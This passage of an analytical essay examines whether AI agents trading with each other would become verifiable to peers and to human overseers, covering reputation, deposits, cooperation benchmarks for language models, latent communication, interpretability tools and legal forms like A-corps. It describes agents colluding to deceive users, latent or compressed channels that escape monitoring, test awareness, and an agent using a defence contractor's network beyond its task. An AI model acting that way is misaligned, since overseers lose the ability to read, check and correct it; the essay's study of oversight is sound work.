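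For AI agents, the equivalents are accounts, permissions and spending limits. Like readable delegates, these put little pressure on anyone to make the networks themselves readable. A company could copy Parliament's time limits almost directly. Suppose it gives an agent control of a $1,200 budget, and the agent's owner earns $10 a month as long as the agent is honest. If the agent receives the whole budget at once, stealing it is worth as much as 120 months of honest work. If the company releases $100 a month and stops at the first sign of theft, the agent can take only $100, or ten months' earnings. An owner who expects the arrangement to last a year then does better with an honest agent. The company can do this without understanding the agent, as long as it can watch the account and stop the payments.

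The side that asked for inspection usually had something the other could not easily get elsewhere. Parliament controlled taxes, and American investors had capital. The United States was richer than the Soviet Union, but the two were closer to equals in missiles, and each opened its sites only because the other did. An agent with thousands of possible customers can avoid the few that insist on inspection, but an agent that depends on one large customer can't. For the dependent agent, the share of partners able to check, *q* in the earlier model, is close to 1. A powerful buyer could therefore start a move toward legible designs that would never begin in a market of small buyers.

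Courts mattered as much as inspection did. English lenders could turn to independent judges, and investors in listed companies can sue. The INF Treaty had a commission but no court, so the final remedy for a violation was to withdraw. AI agents that work for ordinary companies can rely on courts, and some AI rules already require companies to disclose information. Agents too powerful for any court to control would be in the same position as the United States and Russia, and would need to keep inspecting each other for as long as the deal lasted.

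### Where software agents differ

The developer of an AI agent can give a partner an exact copy of it, which the partner can run in thousands of invented situations. Governments cannot be copied, so American inspectors had no comparable way to test how Soviet leaders would behave in a crisis. These tests fall short of a proof for a trained network, but they give the partner far more evidence than any treaty inspector ever had.

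Software is also harder to control because it is easy to copy. A missile is heavy, takes a factory to build, and has to leave through a gate, so a few dozen people with scales and measuring equipment could monitor a large plant. An agent's weights fit on a small disk. An inspector who has read all of one copy still does not know how many others exist, or whether the owner has given one of them more access or different instructions.

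A government cannot simply rewrite its motives. To satisfy William III's lenders, Parliament limited his powers instead. An AI agent or its developer might be able to change the agent's goals and show a partner the result, as in Dai's idea that AIs could all adopt one combined utility function. But either could change the goals again after the inspection. Unless trusted hardware confirms that the same weights are still running, even a perfect inspection goes out of date as soon as the developer releases an update.

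## Trade without inspection: reputation, repeated dealing and deposits

Most trade between strangers happens without either side inspecting the other's motives. A buyer is willing to pay a shop because the shop wants more customers, or because a bank will refund the payment if the goods never arrive. Similar arrangements could let AI agents trade even when others can't inspect them, and the better these arrangements work, the less an agent gains by becoming easier to verify.

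### Meeting the same partner again

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with the current one. It reflects both the chance that there will be a next round and any preference for getting points sooner. An agent that always cooperates gets 2 in every round, which is worth

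2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects gets 3 now and 0 from then on. Cooperating is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3.

An agent that values all its points equally therefore needs only a one-in-three chance of another round. Neither side needs to know anything about the other's goals or code, as long as each can see what the other did.

Repeated dealing supports cooperation only if the players don't know which round is the last. If both know that it is round ten, both defect in round ten. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even when the end is uncertain, cooperation is only one possible outcome, because two agents that expect each other to defect forever have no reason to cooperate.

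Many agents will rarely meet the same partner twice. Reputation can then replace repeated dealing, but only if later partners hear about cheating. Suppose an agent has a new partner each round and, after it cheats, each later partner has heard about it with probability *r*. Those who have heard defect, and the others cooperate and get cheated. The cheater then averages 3(1 − *r*) in later rounds, and honesty is at least as good only if δ*r* ≥ 1/3. The news has to reach about 37% of later partners at δ = 0.9, and two thirds at δ = 0.5.

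### Merchants who could not watch their agents

In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants from North Africa and Sicily, whom historians call the Maghribi traders, did business across the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) might send goods to an agent in Palermo to sell. The agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Hundreds of the traders' letters survived in a synagogue storeroom in Fustat.

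The economist Avner Greif argues from these letters that the traders kept agents honest by refusing to hire anyone who had cheated any member of the group. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) defends several cases, including that of Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a fellow Maghribi's money. Abūn complained to a former associate that the associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and in another letter he wrote that nobody in the region would do business with him. A second trader, Khallūf ben Mūsā, sold an associate's pepper cheaply and later got a better price for his own. He shared the gain with the associate, although he had no legal duty to do so and planned to do less business with him.

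Greif argues that merchants can have a selfish reason to turn away a capable agent who cheated somebody else. An agent whom others will not hire has little future business to lose, so he is more likely to cheat again. A merchant who expects the others to shun him is therefore better off shunning him too.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, reject this account. They point out that the traders formed legal partnerships and took disputes to Jewish courts, and could then turn to the Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. In their view, none of Greif's examples shows that the group punished cheats together. In the published version, they accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped to enforce contracts.

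Greif replied that the studies they cite contain only four disputes between merchants and agents in Jewish courts, and none in a Muslim court. In his account, courts also played a supporting role, because hearings made cheating public. The historian Jessica Goldberg likewise describes traders who used both gossip and the law to manage distant agents.

The letters are good evidence that reputation mattered, but weaker evidence that it could have worked alone, because courts were always available and the surviving papers are an unsystematic sample of what the traders wrote. Whether reputation can work alone is the important question for AI agents that no court can control. Abūn's case also shows how much damage an accusation can do. Greif quotes Goldberg's conclusion that Abūn cleared his name but had little success keeping or finding associates afterwards.

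### What a good name was worth on eBay

Online marketplaces spread news much faster than letters did. On eBay, buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale, and everyone can see the totals. To measure what a good rating is worth, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (*The value of reputation on eBay*, 2006) worked with an established dealer in old postcards who had positive ratings from more than 2,000 people. The dealer made up pairs of similar lots and sold one of each pair under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names. He assigned the lots to the names at random.

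Across 198 pairs of lots, buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more when the dealer sold under his established name than when he used a new one. He sold 63% of the lots listed under his established name and 56% of those listed under new names. Some of the difference may have come from loyal customers, because people who had already bought from him and rated him made up 17% of bidders on the lots under his established name and 11% on the others.

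In a second test with 35 pairs, the researchers gave some of the new names one or two negative ratings and found no effect on what buyers would pay. They suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score and didn't open the details. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a marketplace can publish a breach without partners acting on it, which lowers *r* just as if the news had not reached them.

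The premium was worth about $1.23 on a typical lot, which sold for $15. A seller who kept a buyer's $15 and the postcards, and then had to start again under a new name, would lose about $15 in premiums over the next 12 sales. A seller with a regular business would therefore do better to stay honest. But a seller who could steal $15,000 in a single deal would need more than 12,000 such sales to lose as much, so a rating that protects postcard buyers would not protect the buyer in that deal.

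### Who holds the deposit, and who judges the breach

A deposit can work even when two parties will never meet again and nobody will hear how they behaved. The earlier example used 1.5 points, but any forfeit *F* above 1 point is enough, because defecting gains a player exactly 1 point whatever the other player does. The deposit has to exceed what the cheater gains, which may be much less than what the victim loses.

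This assumes a judge who never makes mistakes. If the judge catches a breach with probability *p* and wrongly punishes an honest player with probability *e*, the condition becomes

(*p* − *e*)*F* > 1.

With a judge who catches 80% of breaches and wrongly punishes 10% of honest players, a deposit of 1.5 points is just enough. If the figures are 60% and 30%, the deposit has to exceed 3.3 points, and an honest player loses about 1 point per deal to wrongful punishment, half the deal's value. So deposits are most useful for breaches that are easy to establish, such as a missed payment, and much less useful for promises like "I will give you my best advice".

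The holder of a deposit needs a reason to give it back. If each party holds the other's deposit, as in Schelling's example of ancient enemies exchanging hostages, either can invent a breach and keep the deposit. A third party avoids this problem but could steal both deposits, and a program can hold them safely only if it can detect a breach. Even when a trustworthy holder exists, people may not use it. Resnick and colleagues note that buyers could have an escrow service hold their payment until they had accepted the goods, but seldom did.

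A contract can achieve the same result without a deposit if something can collect payments afterwards. Suppose each player must pay the other *M* points if the other cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 2. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 3 − *M* and the cooperator gets *M* − 1. So if *M* is greater than 1, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

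### Six language models and four dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these arrangements using the same language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that did not. Every model was told to maximise its own points.

The models played four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection earned each player 1 point instead of 0, which raises the threshold for repeated play from one third to one half. In the public goods game, three players each decided whether to pay into a pot that grew by half and was then shared equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from $2 to $5, and the seller with the lower price gained at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player chose whether to invest more money with the other, who chose whether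 to share the returns.

In the repetition setup, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. In the reputation setup, partners changed every round. Players in one version saw their partner's recent record, and in a fuller version they also saw the records of that partner's previous partners. In theory the fuller record is valuable because, without it, an agent that defected to punish a cheat looks like a cheat.

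The other two arrangements let players commit themselves. Each model proposed a payment contract or a *mediator*, a third party that follows a published plan and moves for any player who delegates to it. The models then voted on which proposal to use. A good mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if both players use it and defects if only one does, so no player can do better by staying out. It is like a readable delegate that both sides share.

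Tewolde and colleagues proved that each arrangement can in principle support full cooperation, though the reputation result requires the fuller record. In practice the results varied widely. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, with 0% for universal defection and 100% for universal cooperation:

| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
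|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Contracts did best on average, mainly because of the public goods game, where it is hard to punish one free rider without hurting the third player. Repetition did better than contracts in the trust game. Mediators did worse partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to use the mediator the group had chosen.

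Reputation worked poorly because the models misused the records. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history at all, so a good record brought no reward. Results were worse with the fuller record, perhaps because the models could not keep track of so much history. Stronger models have since replaced all six, and they may handle long records better.

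The researchers also simulated competition by letting the models that scored better become more common. Without any arrangement, the gain fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition the gain rose to 99%, and with mediators and contracts it rose to nearly 100%. They could not run this simulation for reputation. Selection can therefore produce almost complete cooperation among opaque networks that never read one another.

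It also seems to have happened without the models trying to be readable. A judge model searched their reasoning for 15 kinds of justification and almost never found the one about choosing a simple strategy that others could easily understand. The most common were self-interest and the search for a stable strategy.

These results probably overstate how well contracts and mediators work, because the game itself carried out every agreement. No player could bribe the mediator or refuse to pay. Repetition needed no such enforcement, which makes its 99% more impressive. It also makes the result more worrying for overseers. A court or an escrow service can refuse to enforce an agreement between two agents to deceive their users, but two agents that expect to keep meeting can hold each other to it without outside help.

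### Where the substitutes run out

Repeated dealing fails first in a merger, because once the AIs have handed everything to a successor, neither has a next round in which to punish the other, so δ is zero. A deposit doesn't help either if the original AIs no longer exist to claim it.

Parties can sometimes avoid such a final step by dividing a large deal into small ones. Two rivals could each destroy 1% of their missiles at a time and stop if the other did. Two AIs could hand over their resources gradually and watch what the successor did with them. This protects them against a successor that misbehaves from the start, but one that wanted everything for one side could share fairly until it controlled most of the resources, and by then neither original AI could take them back.

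Deposits have a different limit, because nobody can put up more than they own. If betrayal would let one AI seize everything an equally rich rival has, its deposit would have to be about its entire wealth. Whoever held both deposits would then be richer than either party and would be the one they most needed to trust. There may be no suitable holder for the deposits of the most powerful agents. Dai saw the same problem with mergers that stop at two blocs, because no third party is left to check them.

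Reputation depends on stable identities, and software can change its identity easily. On eBay, a seller could register again and start with a score of zero. If a cheat can return under a new name, partners have to distrust all newcomers. Suppose each new identity loses *N* points before others trust it. An agent that cheats and changes identity every round gains 1 extra point each time but loses *N* in the next round, so cheating is unprofitable once δ*N* exceeds 1. The newcomer's loss works like a deposit, except that honest newcomers lose it too and never get it back.

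Copying makes this harder. An agent that has built up a good record and earns 20 points a day from ten honest deals could launch thousands of copies and cheat 10,000 partners at once. It would gain 30,000 points before the news spread, about four years of honest earnings. Partners could guard against this by limiting how fast a trusted agent may expand. They could also keep a single record for the owner and all the owner's copies, so that a breach by any copy counts against them all. This requires a reliable way to establish who owns an agent, which is much easier than finding out what its network will do.

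### What is left for legible designs

These substitutes weaken the incentive to become legible by raising *V* in the adoption inequality, *q*(2 − *V*) > *c*. If contracts secure 80% of the possible gain, as they did for the six models, *V* is about 1.6. An agent that loses 0.1 points by becoming legible would then benefit from redesign only if more than a quarter of its partners were legible. If competition raises the share to 99%, as it did with repetition, *V* is 1.98. Becoming legible would then gain the agent only 0.02 points per deal, before subtracting any such loss, even if every partner could read it. The conversion is rough because the four games have different payoffs, but the remaining pressure is clearly very small for ordinary repeated trade.

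Newcomers are a partial exception. An honest agent with no record has a low *V* until partners learn to trust it, so it has more to gain from being readable than an established competitor does. But if it can afford a deposit, it may not need to redesign itself.

Most of the pressure toward verifiable designs must therefore come from deals that are too large or too final for reputation, repeated dealing or deposits to secure. Someone who accepts Dai's argument can reply that these deals matter most. An agent that prospers from a million small contracts can still lose everything to a rival alliance it could not join, and two AIs that merge may control more than all the smaller traders together. If so, these substitutes for inspection could secure 99% of deals and still fail to secure the ones that decide who holds power.

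However, competition prepares agents poorly for such deals, because markets favour a design by rewarding it over many transactions, and a merger may happen only once. Until then, an agent that spends resources on legibility earns slightly less than its opaque rivals and could disappear before any merger takes place. An agent could instead stay opaque and build a legible successor when a merger became possible, as in Dai's 2008 proposal, if it were able to. It would need either foresight of its own or a developer that had planned for the merger, and a developer selling agents for ordinary trade would see no demand for such planning in its sales.

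## Readable to other AI systems, readable to people

Agents could still gain from letting their partners check them when a deal is too large or too hard to reverse for reputation and deposits to secure it. But the partner doing the checking is another AI system, which may read an agent very differently than a person would. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. An agent could become much easier for other AI systems to check without becoming any more monitorable.

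### Proofs that people can confirm but not follow

Anyone can confirm a formal proof with a small checker like the one Tegmark described. A person who runs it gets the same result as the most capable AI, but may not understand the statement being proved.

Suppose two AIs, A and B, want to merge, and they prove that their successor will give A's goals at least 40% of the weight. The proof needs a definition of A's goals. If A stores them in a network with 20 billion weights, that network is the definition. B may have a good way to work out what the network scores highly. A human overseer who runs the proof checker learns that the 40% guarantee holds, but not what the successor will build.

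The premises cause a similar problem. A proof that the successor will never harm B might start from a model of factories, markets and people that is millions of lines long. No person could read them all, and a single false line could make the proof worthless. The overseer would have to ask an AI whether the premises were true, and would then need a reason to trust that AI.

Other statements, such as "No payment leaves this account without two signatures from staff," take a person seconds to understand, however long the proof is. Proofs about limits are therefore likely to reassure both peers and overseers, while proofs about goals, which matter most in a merger, may reassure only the peers.

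### Convincing one party and nobody else

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. A common illustration uses two balls that differ only in colour, one red and one green. Alice wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Ben puts both behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Alice then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

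He also can't convince anyone else. If he shows Carol a recording, she has no reason to believe it, because he and Alice could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. An AI agent could use this kind of proof to reassure a trading partner and leave the partner's overseers with a record that proves nothing to them. Other versions produce a file that anyone can check. An overseer could insist on those, but would still learn only that the statement the agents chose to prove is true.

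Agents have honest reasons to want this much privacy. The buyer whose delegate contained the line "accept any price up to 900" lost money because the seller could read it. A zero-knowledge proof would let the buyer show that it could afford the deal without revealing that limit.

These proofs can establish only claims that someone knows how to state precisely. They can show that a network with secret weights produced a certain answer or passed a fixed test, but not that it has good intentions. For a large network, producing the proof also takes far more computation than running the network. Where the proofs work, they let an agent make one fact about itself verifiable while keeping everything else hidden, which is less than most overseers would want.

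### Agents that pass on their internal state

Peers and overseers could also read different things if agents stop using words to communicate. When a language model reads a text, it computes numbers for every word fragment at every layer and keeps some of them as a working memory, which engineers call the KV cache. Normally an agent writes its output in words, and the next agent reads them and computes its own numbers. In *latent communication*, the first agent sends the numbers instead of words.

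Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with models of 3 to 14 billion weights on nine sets of problems in maths, science, common sense and programming. In one arrangement, copies of a model worked in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The first three passed on their working memory, and only the solver wrote in words. Compared with teams whose members wrote to one another, these teams finished 4 to 4.3 times faster and produced 71 to 84% fewer word fragments. The largest gain in accuracy over the ordinary alternatives, which included a single model working alone, was 14.6%.

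When copies of a model didn't write to each other, speed improved more dependably than accuracy. On a set of easy science questions, the smallest Qwen3 model in the study went from 96.4% to 98.6% correct, and its output fell from 2,420 word fragments to 581. The next larger model's accuracy slipped from 99.1% to 98.8%.

*Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen such methods, explains why words lose information. One word fragment can carry about 15 to 17 bits, while the numbers behind it have room for more than 40,000 bits. A sender would need roughly 2,500 fragments to match that capacity. Much of the space may hold nothing useful, but some of it records the alternatives the model considered and how sure it was, which a short message usually leaves out. The drawback, according to Liu, is that people can't read the numbers without special tools.

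Being able to read agents' messages is useful to an overseer, but somebody has to pay for it. Suppose a team of agents charges $1 a task and finishes 100 tasks an hour when it communicates in words, or 400 when it passes on internal state. A customer who wanted every message in words would have to pay about $4 a task for the team to earn as much per hour.

So far, the gains are mostly available to agents that have little need to inspect each other. *Agent Primitives* (2026) tested only agents running the same model, and *KVMARK* (2026) explains that one agent's memory fits into another because the two share an architecture. Copies of one network can already recognise each other by comparing files. Researchers have also begun to translate internal states between different models, but an agent that accepts another's working memory carries on as if it had produced the contents itself, which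 is dangerous if the other agent is a competitor. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) notes that earlier work mainly studied agents that cooperate, and examines teams in which some members are dishonest.

Liu recommends that agents communicate in words when they belong to different organisations or when people need to oversee them. If that advice is right, agents that trade with strangers will keep using a form people can read, and unreadable channels will grow among each company's own agents. Two companies that regularly dealt with each other could still agree on a shared internal format once the saving was large enough.

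### Would a shared language help people?

A forum post from 2020, *AGIs as collectives*, considered a group of AIs that together do the work of one much more powerful system. Its author hoped that people would understand such a group more easily than a single AI, because its members would have to communicate in a standardised language, while the parts of a single AI could each develop a private way of signalling. But AIs can communicate faster than people do, so the post suggested limiting how much data the members could send each other.

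One commenter agreed with part of this. If the AIs have one bit of vital information and gigabytes of slightly useful information, a tight limit forces them to send the vital bit. But a limit also rewards compression, which removes the regular patterns that codebreakers look for. A perfectly compressed message looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to unpack it.

Recent experiments fit the commenter's worry better than the post's hope. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that agents can send only selected parts of their internal state and do nearly as well as when they send all of it. *KVMARK* mentions another method that keeps only 10 to 20% of the positions in the memory. The messages get shorter, but they are still lists of numbers. Limiting how much data agents can send would help people read the messages only if the agents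 also had to use words, and even then they could settle on abbreviations that outsiders don't know.

Overseers have one advantage over codebreakers because developers own both the sending and receiving models, so they can run the receiver on any message and see how it responds. This shows the message's effect in one situation, but not everything the message contains.

Some organisations want developers to hold back until people can read such messages. Redwood Research (2026), which studies AI safety, warned that agents exchanging internal states could quickly become much harder to monitor. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer, "all else equal", designs that have to write out long chains of reasoning, until other methods give similar insight into a model. All else is not equal if an unreadable design makes a team four times faster, so a developer could follow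 the advice and still choose that design.

### Turning internal activity into words

If people could translate a network's internal activity into ordinary language, agents could exchange whatever they liked and overseers could still follow. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to do this by training two language models together. The first turns a snapshot of the target model's activity into a few paragraphs of text, and the second tries to rebuild the snapshot from the text alone. Both models earn a higher reward the closer the rebuilt snapshot is to the original.

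The explanations helped in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was a Russian speaker, and the researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. In a staged scenario, the model declined a chance to blackmail an engineer. It didn't mention any suspicion that the scenario was staged, but the explanations included the thought "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

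Such readings could help both trading partners and overseers judge how far to trust an agent's test record. Nobody can check directly what a model believes, but, as one would expect, the readings indicated awareness of a test more often in tests than in real use, and less often when the researchers made a test more realistic.

However, the training rewards text that a machine can turn back into numbers, whether or not the text is true or even readable. The researchers first trained the two models on summaries written by Claude, and the explanations stayed readable afterwards, though the writing got steadily worse. The explanations also often contained false details. For example, an explanation of a passage about a dynasty's records might include a false claim that the passage mentioned a particular king.

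*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much of the truth in these explanations came from the starting summaries. It trained one pair of models on summaries giving Claude's best guesses about what a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was thinking, and another pair on guesses Claude was told to make false. Both pairs then went through the same final training.

| | Started from best guesses | Started from false guesses |
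|---|---|---|
| True claims before the final training | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Variation in the activity that the second model could rebuild | 70% | 68% |

The explanations in the right-hand column would badly mislead a person, yet the second model did almost as well with them. One likely reason is that both kinds of explanation usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the model could rebuild most of the activity from that word. It had learned which part of the explanation to use, but a person would have no reason to trust one paragraph more than the others.

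This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether making explanations legible to machines also makes them legible to people, and here it didn't. Training for the machine reader even reduced the share of true claims in the normal explanations. The result comes from one small, older model and a reduced training set. Anthropic's explanations for Opus 4.6 were more accurate, and 64% of their claims about general themes and 24% of their claims about details held up. Anthropic also found that explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour as training went on, and that rewording them or translating them into French only slightly reduced the accuracy of the rebuilt activity. So the machine got most of what it used from the ordinary meaning of the text, at least when the starting summaries were honest.

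### What the interpretability teams now expect

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Turning a network's activity into text is one direction that seems to be working, and Anthropic already runs monitors built on it. But Lindsey cautions that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

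The need for them is growing because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Loss of Oversight* (2026), by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with 25 experts. The institute's summary of the report says that much current oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode unless somebody acts.

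Readability declined as a side effect of developers' efforts to build more capable models, not because agents wanted privacy from people or trust from each other. Trade between agents would have to counter that trend to leave people better informed than they are now.

### The case that people benefit too

A simple structure makes information easier for both programs and people to read. The first programs to use websites had to extract prices and dates from pages designed for people. Many site owners then published interfaces for programs, in which a price appears as a number labeled "price". Programs make fewer mistakes with these interfaces, and programmers can read them too. A standard format for AI contracts could work the same way, with separate fields for the amount, deadline and penalty.

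Agents that have never dealt with each other also need a language they both already know. Human language is the only format nearly all of today's agents share, and courts, insurers and customers use it too. An agent that wants to deal with thousands of others gains little from a private code that only a few of them understand.

Overseers often have better access to an AI system than its peers do. Anthropic's translation method begins with copies of the model it reads, which the developer has and a rival company usually doesn't. If AI systems learn to read each other's weights, as they already can with very small networks, a developer could run the same reader on its own agents and ask for the answer in English. The developer would still have to check that the English was true, because the experiment with false guesses shows how much a reader can mislead people while remaining useful to a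 machine.

### The case that they may not

Even messages in plain English are hard to oversee when there are too many to read. If 1,000 agents each send ten 200-word messages an hour, they produce 2 million words an hour, which would take a person 133 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading a random 1% would occupy one or two people full time and leave a 99% chance of missing any given harmful message. An AI monitor could read everything, but people would then depend on what it flags. Plain English still has an advantage here, because a person can read a flagged message and judge whether the alarm was justified.

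Peers may also need to know much less than overseers do. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations, programs could cooperate with only partial information about each other. For a single trade, a partner might be satisfied with an estimate of the chance that the agent will cheat, produced by a network trained on the agent's internal activity. An overseer could see that estimate and learn nothing about how the agent treats its users.

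Agents may not need to become legible to work together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many opaque agents had coordinated over several days.

The two cases mostly apply to different parts of an agent's work. Spillover is most likely in contracts between companies, where the terms have to be clear to courts and customers anyway, and least likely inside a fleet of copies, where speed matters and nobody outside reads the messages. A company could let the copies communicate in a form people can't read, but require them to put any resulting plan in words and list each action before an agent takes it. That would work for a purchase or a software update, but not for a merger, where nobody can list the successor's decisions in advance.

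## Laws and market rules that would reward verifiable AI designs

Governments can encourage AI designs that people can read, even before trading partners demand them, by rewarding them with legal rights, lighter supervision, protection from lawsuits or permission to go ahead with a product.

How strongly a reward favours verifiable designs depends on who else can collect it. Suppose a certificate is worth *R* to a developer, and a verifiable system costs *c* more to build than an opaque one. A verifiable system obtains the certificate with probability *p* and an opaque one with probability *e*. The verifiable design is then the better business choice only if

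(*p* − *e*)*R* > *c*.

If 90% of verifiable systems and 80% of opaque ones obtain a certificate worth $1 billion, developers have a reason to spend up to $100 million on making a system verifiable. If both kinds obtain it equally often, developers have no reason to spend anything, however much it is worth.

### Companies owned by people and run by AIs

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation or *A-corp*, which would be run by AIs and owned by identifiable people. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Salib and Goldstein (2026) also argue that AIs should have contract and property rights. Without such rights, they expect people and AIs to end up in something like a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other.

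The A-corp is meant to solve a problem of identification. In the article's main example, a household asks Claude to improve its internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself and brings in other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI finds that the home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use the network. A court needs to know which person was responsible, and Arbel and colleagues call this *thin* identity. They argue that the court also needs *thick* identity, which singles out an AI actor with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever has to change its behaviour.

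When someone sets up an A-corp, its AI manager receives a secret cryptographic key. An act counts as the A-corp's only if it is signed with that key or with a more limited token issued by the keyholder. One copy of Claude might receive a token for inspecting network settings, and another might receive one for spending up to $100. A bank checks the signature and the limit without needing to know how many AIs are in the A-corp.

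Arbel and colleagues expect these rules to produce coherent agents in the following way:

1. Whatever their goals, AIs need resources, above all computing power, and they will hold those resources through A-corps.
2. Courts can take an A-corp's property when it breaks a contract or harms someone, so the AIs that depend on this property have a reason to avoid such losses.
3. Any AI with full permissions can spend everything, and the other AIs have no legal remedy. A keyholder will therefore give broad powers only to AIs that it is confident share its goals, and narrow or temporary powers to the rest.
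4. Some keyholders will choose badly. If two AIs with conflicting goals both gain full control, each will hurry to spend the money before the other does, until the A-corp can't pay for the computing power it runs on.
5. The surviving A-corps will be those whose managers pursue consistent goals. Each will be a lasting unit that courts can identify and that responds to fines.

They call such entities legally legible, but this legibility is narrower than a trading partner would want. A court would know whom to fine, but the process is supposed to work without any person learning what the AIs prefer, so a partner would still not know what the A-corp was going to do.

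### Do the steps hold?

The first step works only if AIs have no easier way to get resources. An AI that can use its owner's bank account, or run on stolen computing power, doesn't need an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough, and suggest that governments could eventually require A-corps for capable agents and enforce this by controlling access to American markets and to computing power.

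The second step depends on how much the A-corp owns. Suppose it can make $50,000 by cheating, and a court catches it half the time and then takes the $50,000 and everything else it owns. Leaving aside future earnings, an A-corp that starts with $1,000 gains $24,500 on average by cheating. Honesty is the better choice only if it starts with more than $50,000, or more than $200,000 if courts catch one cheat in five. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, which normally protects the owners' other property, although courts could make owners pay if they had put too little money into the company. Making owners pay would give them a reason to be careful, but it would do little to deter the AIs, which was the purpose of thick identity.

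Only the third step of the scheme directly rewards readable AI. If an AI manager can tell what another AI wants, it can safely give that AI more power than an equally skilled one it can't read. But the reader here is another AI, and it could more easily hire copies of itself. Even this isn't always safe. A Claude that wants users to get help can trust its copies, but if it wants to be the AI that helps them, its copies are rivals. Arbel and colleagues also concede that AIs may not know their own goals any better than people do, and rely on selection to correct the mistakes.

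Selection is the weakest part of the argument. Arbel and colleagues support it mainly by comparing A-corps with human companies, which also go bankrupt when their managers waste money. But Dai used large companies as an example of poor coordination, because their staff shirk and build private empires. Bankruptcy has been removing badly run companies for centuries, and the survivors still have these problems, because a company only has to waste less than its competitors to stay in business.

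Selection also removes A-corps that lose money, whether or not their goals are harmful. An A-corp that profits from a harm courts rarely detect will survive, and the more coherent it is, the better it will hide what it does. The article makes a good case that A-corps would give courts a target with money to lose. Its case that they would develop coherent goals is much weaker. An opaque network could also run an A-corp as soon as it received a key.

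In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, the law professor Robert Rhee (2026) takes a different approach to companies run by AI managers. He would have owners write duties of loyalty and care into the manager's contract, monitor the manager closely and keep the power to remove it. This also relies on supervision and doesn't require anyone to be able to read the manager's goals.

### Standards and certificates

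The European Union already offers developers a legal reward for meeting technical standards. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. If a system follows the relevant *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, authorities presume that it meets the requirements those standards cover. This *presumption of conformity* spares the developer from showing compliance another way. Following the standards also lets developers of some biometric systems skip an outside assessment. For a large company, breaking the requirements can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

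In most cases the developer does the assessment itself. One requirement concerns design. Developers must build high-risk systems so that the businesses using them can interpret the output and use it properly. But a developer can largely meet this requirement by adding clear instructions, accuracy figures and an explanation tool to an opaque network. The Act doesn't require anyone to show what goals the network would pursue.

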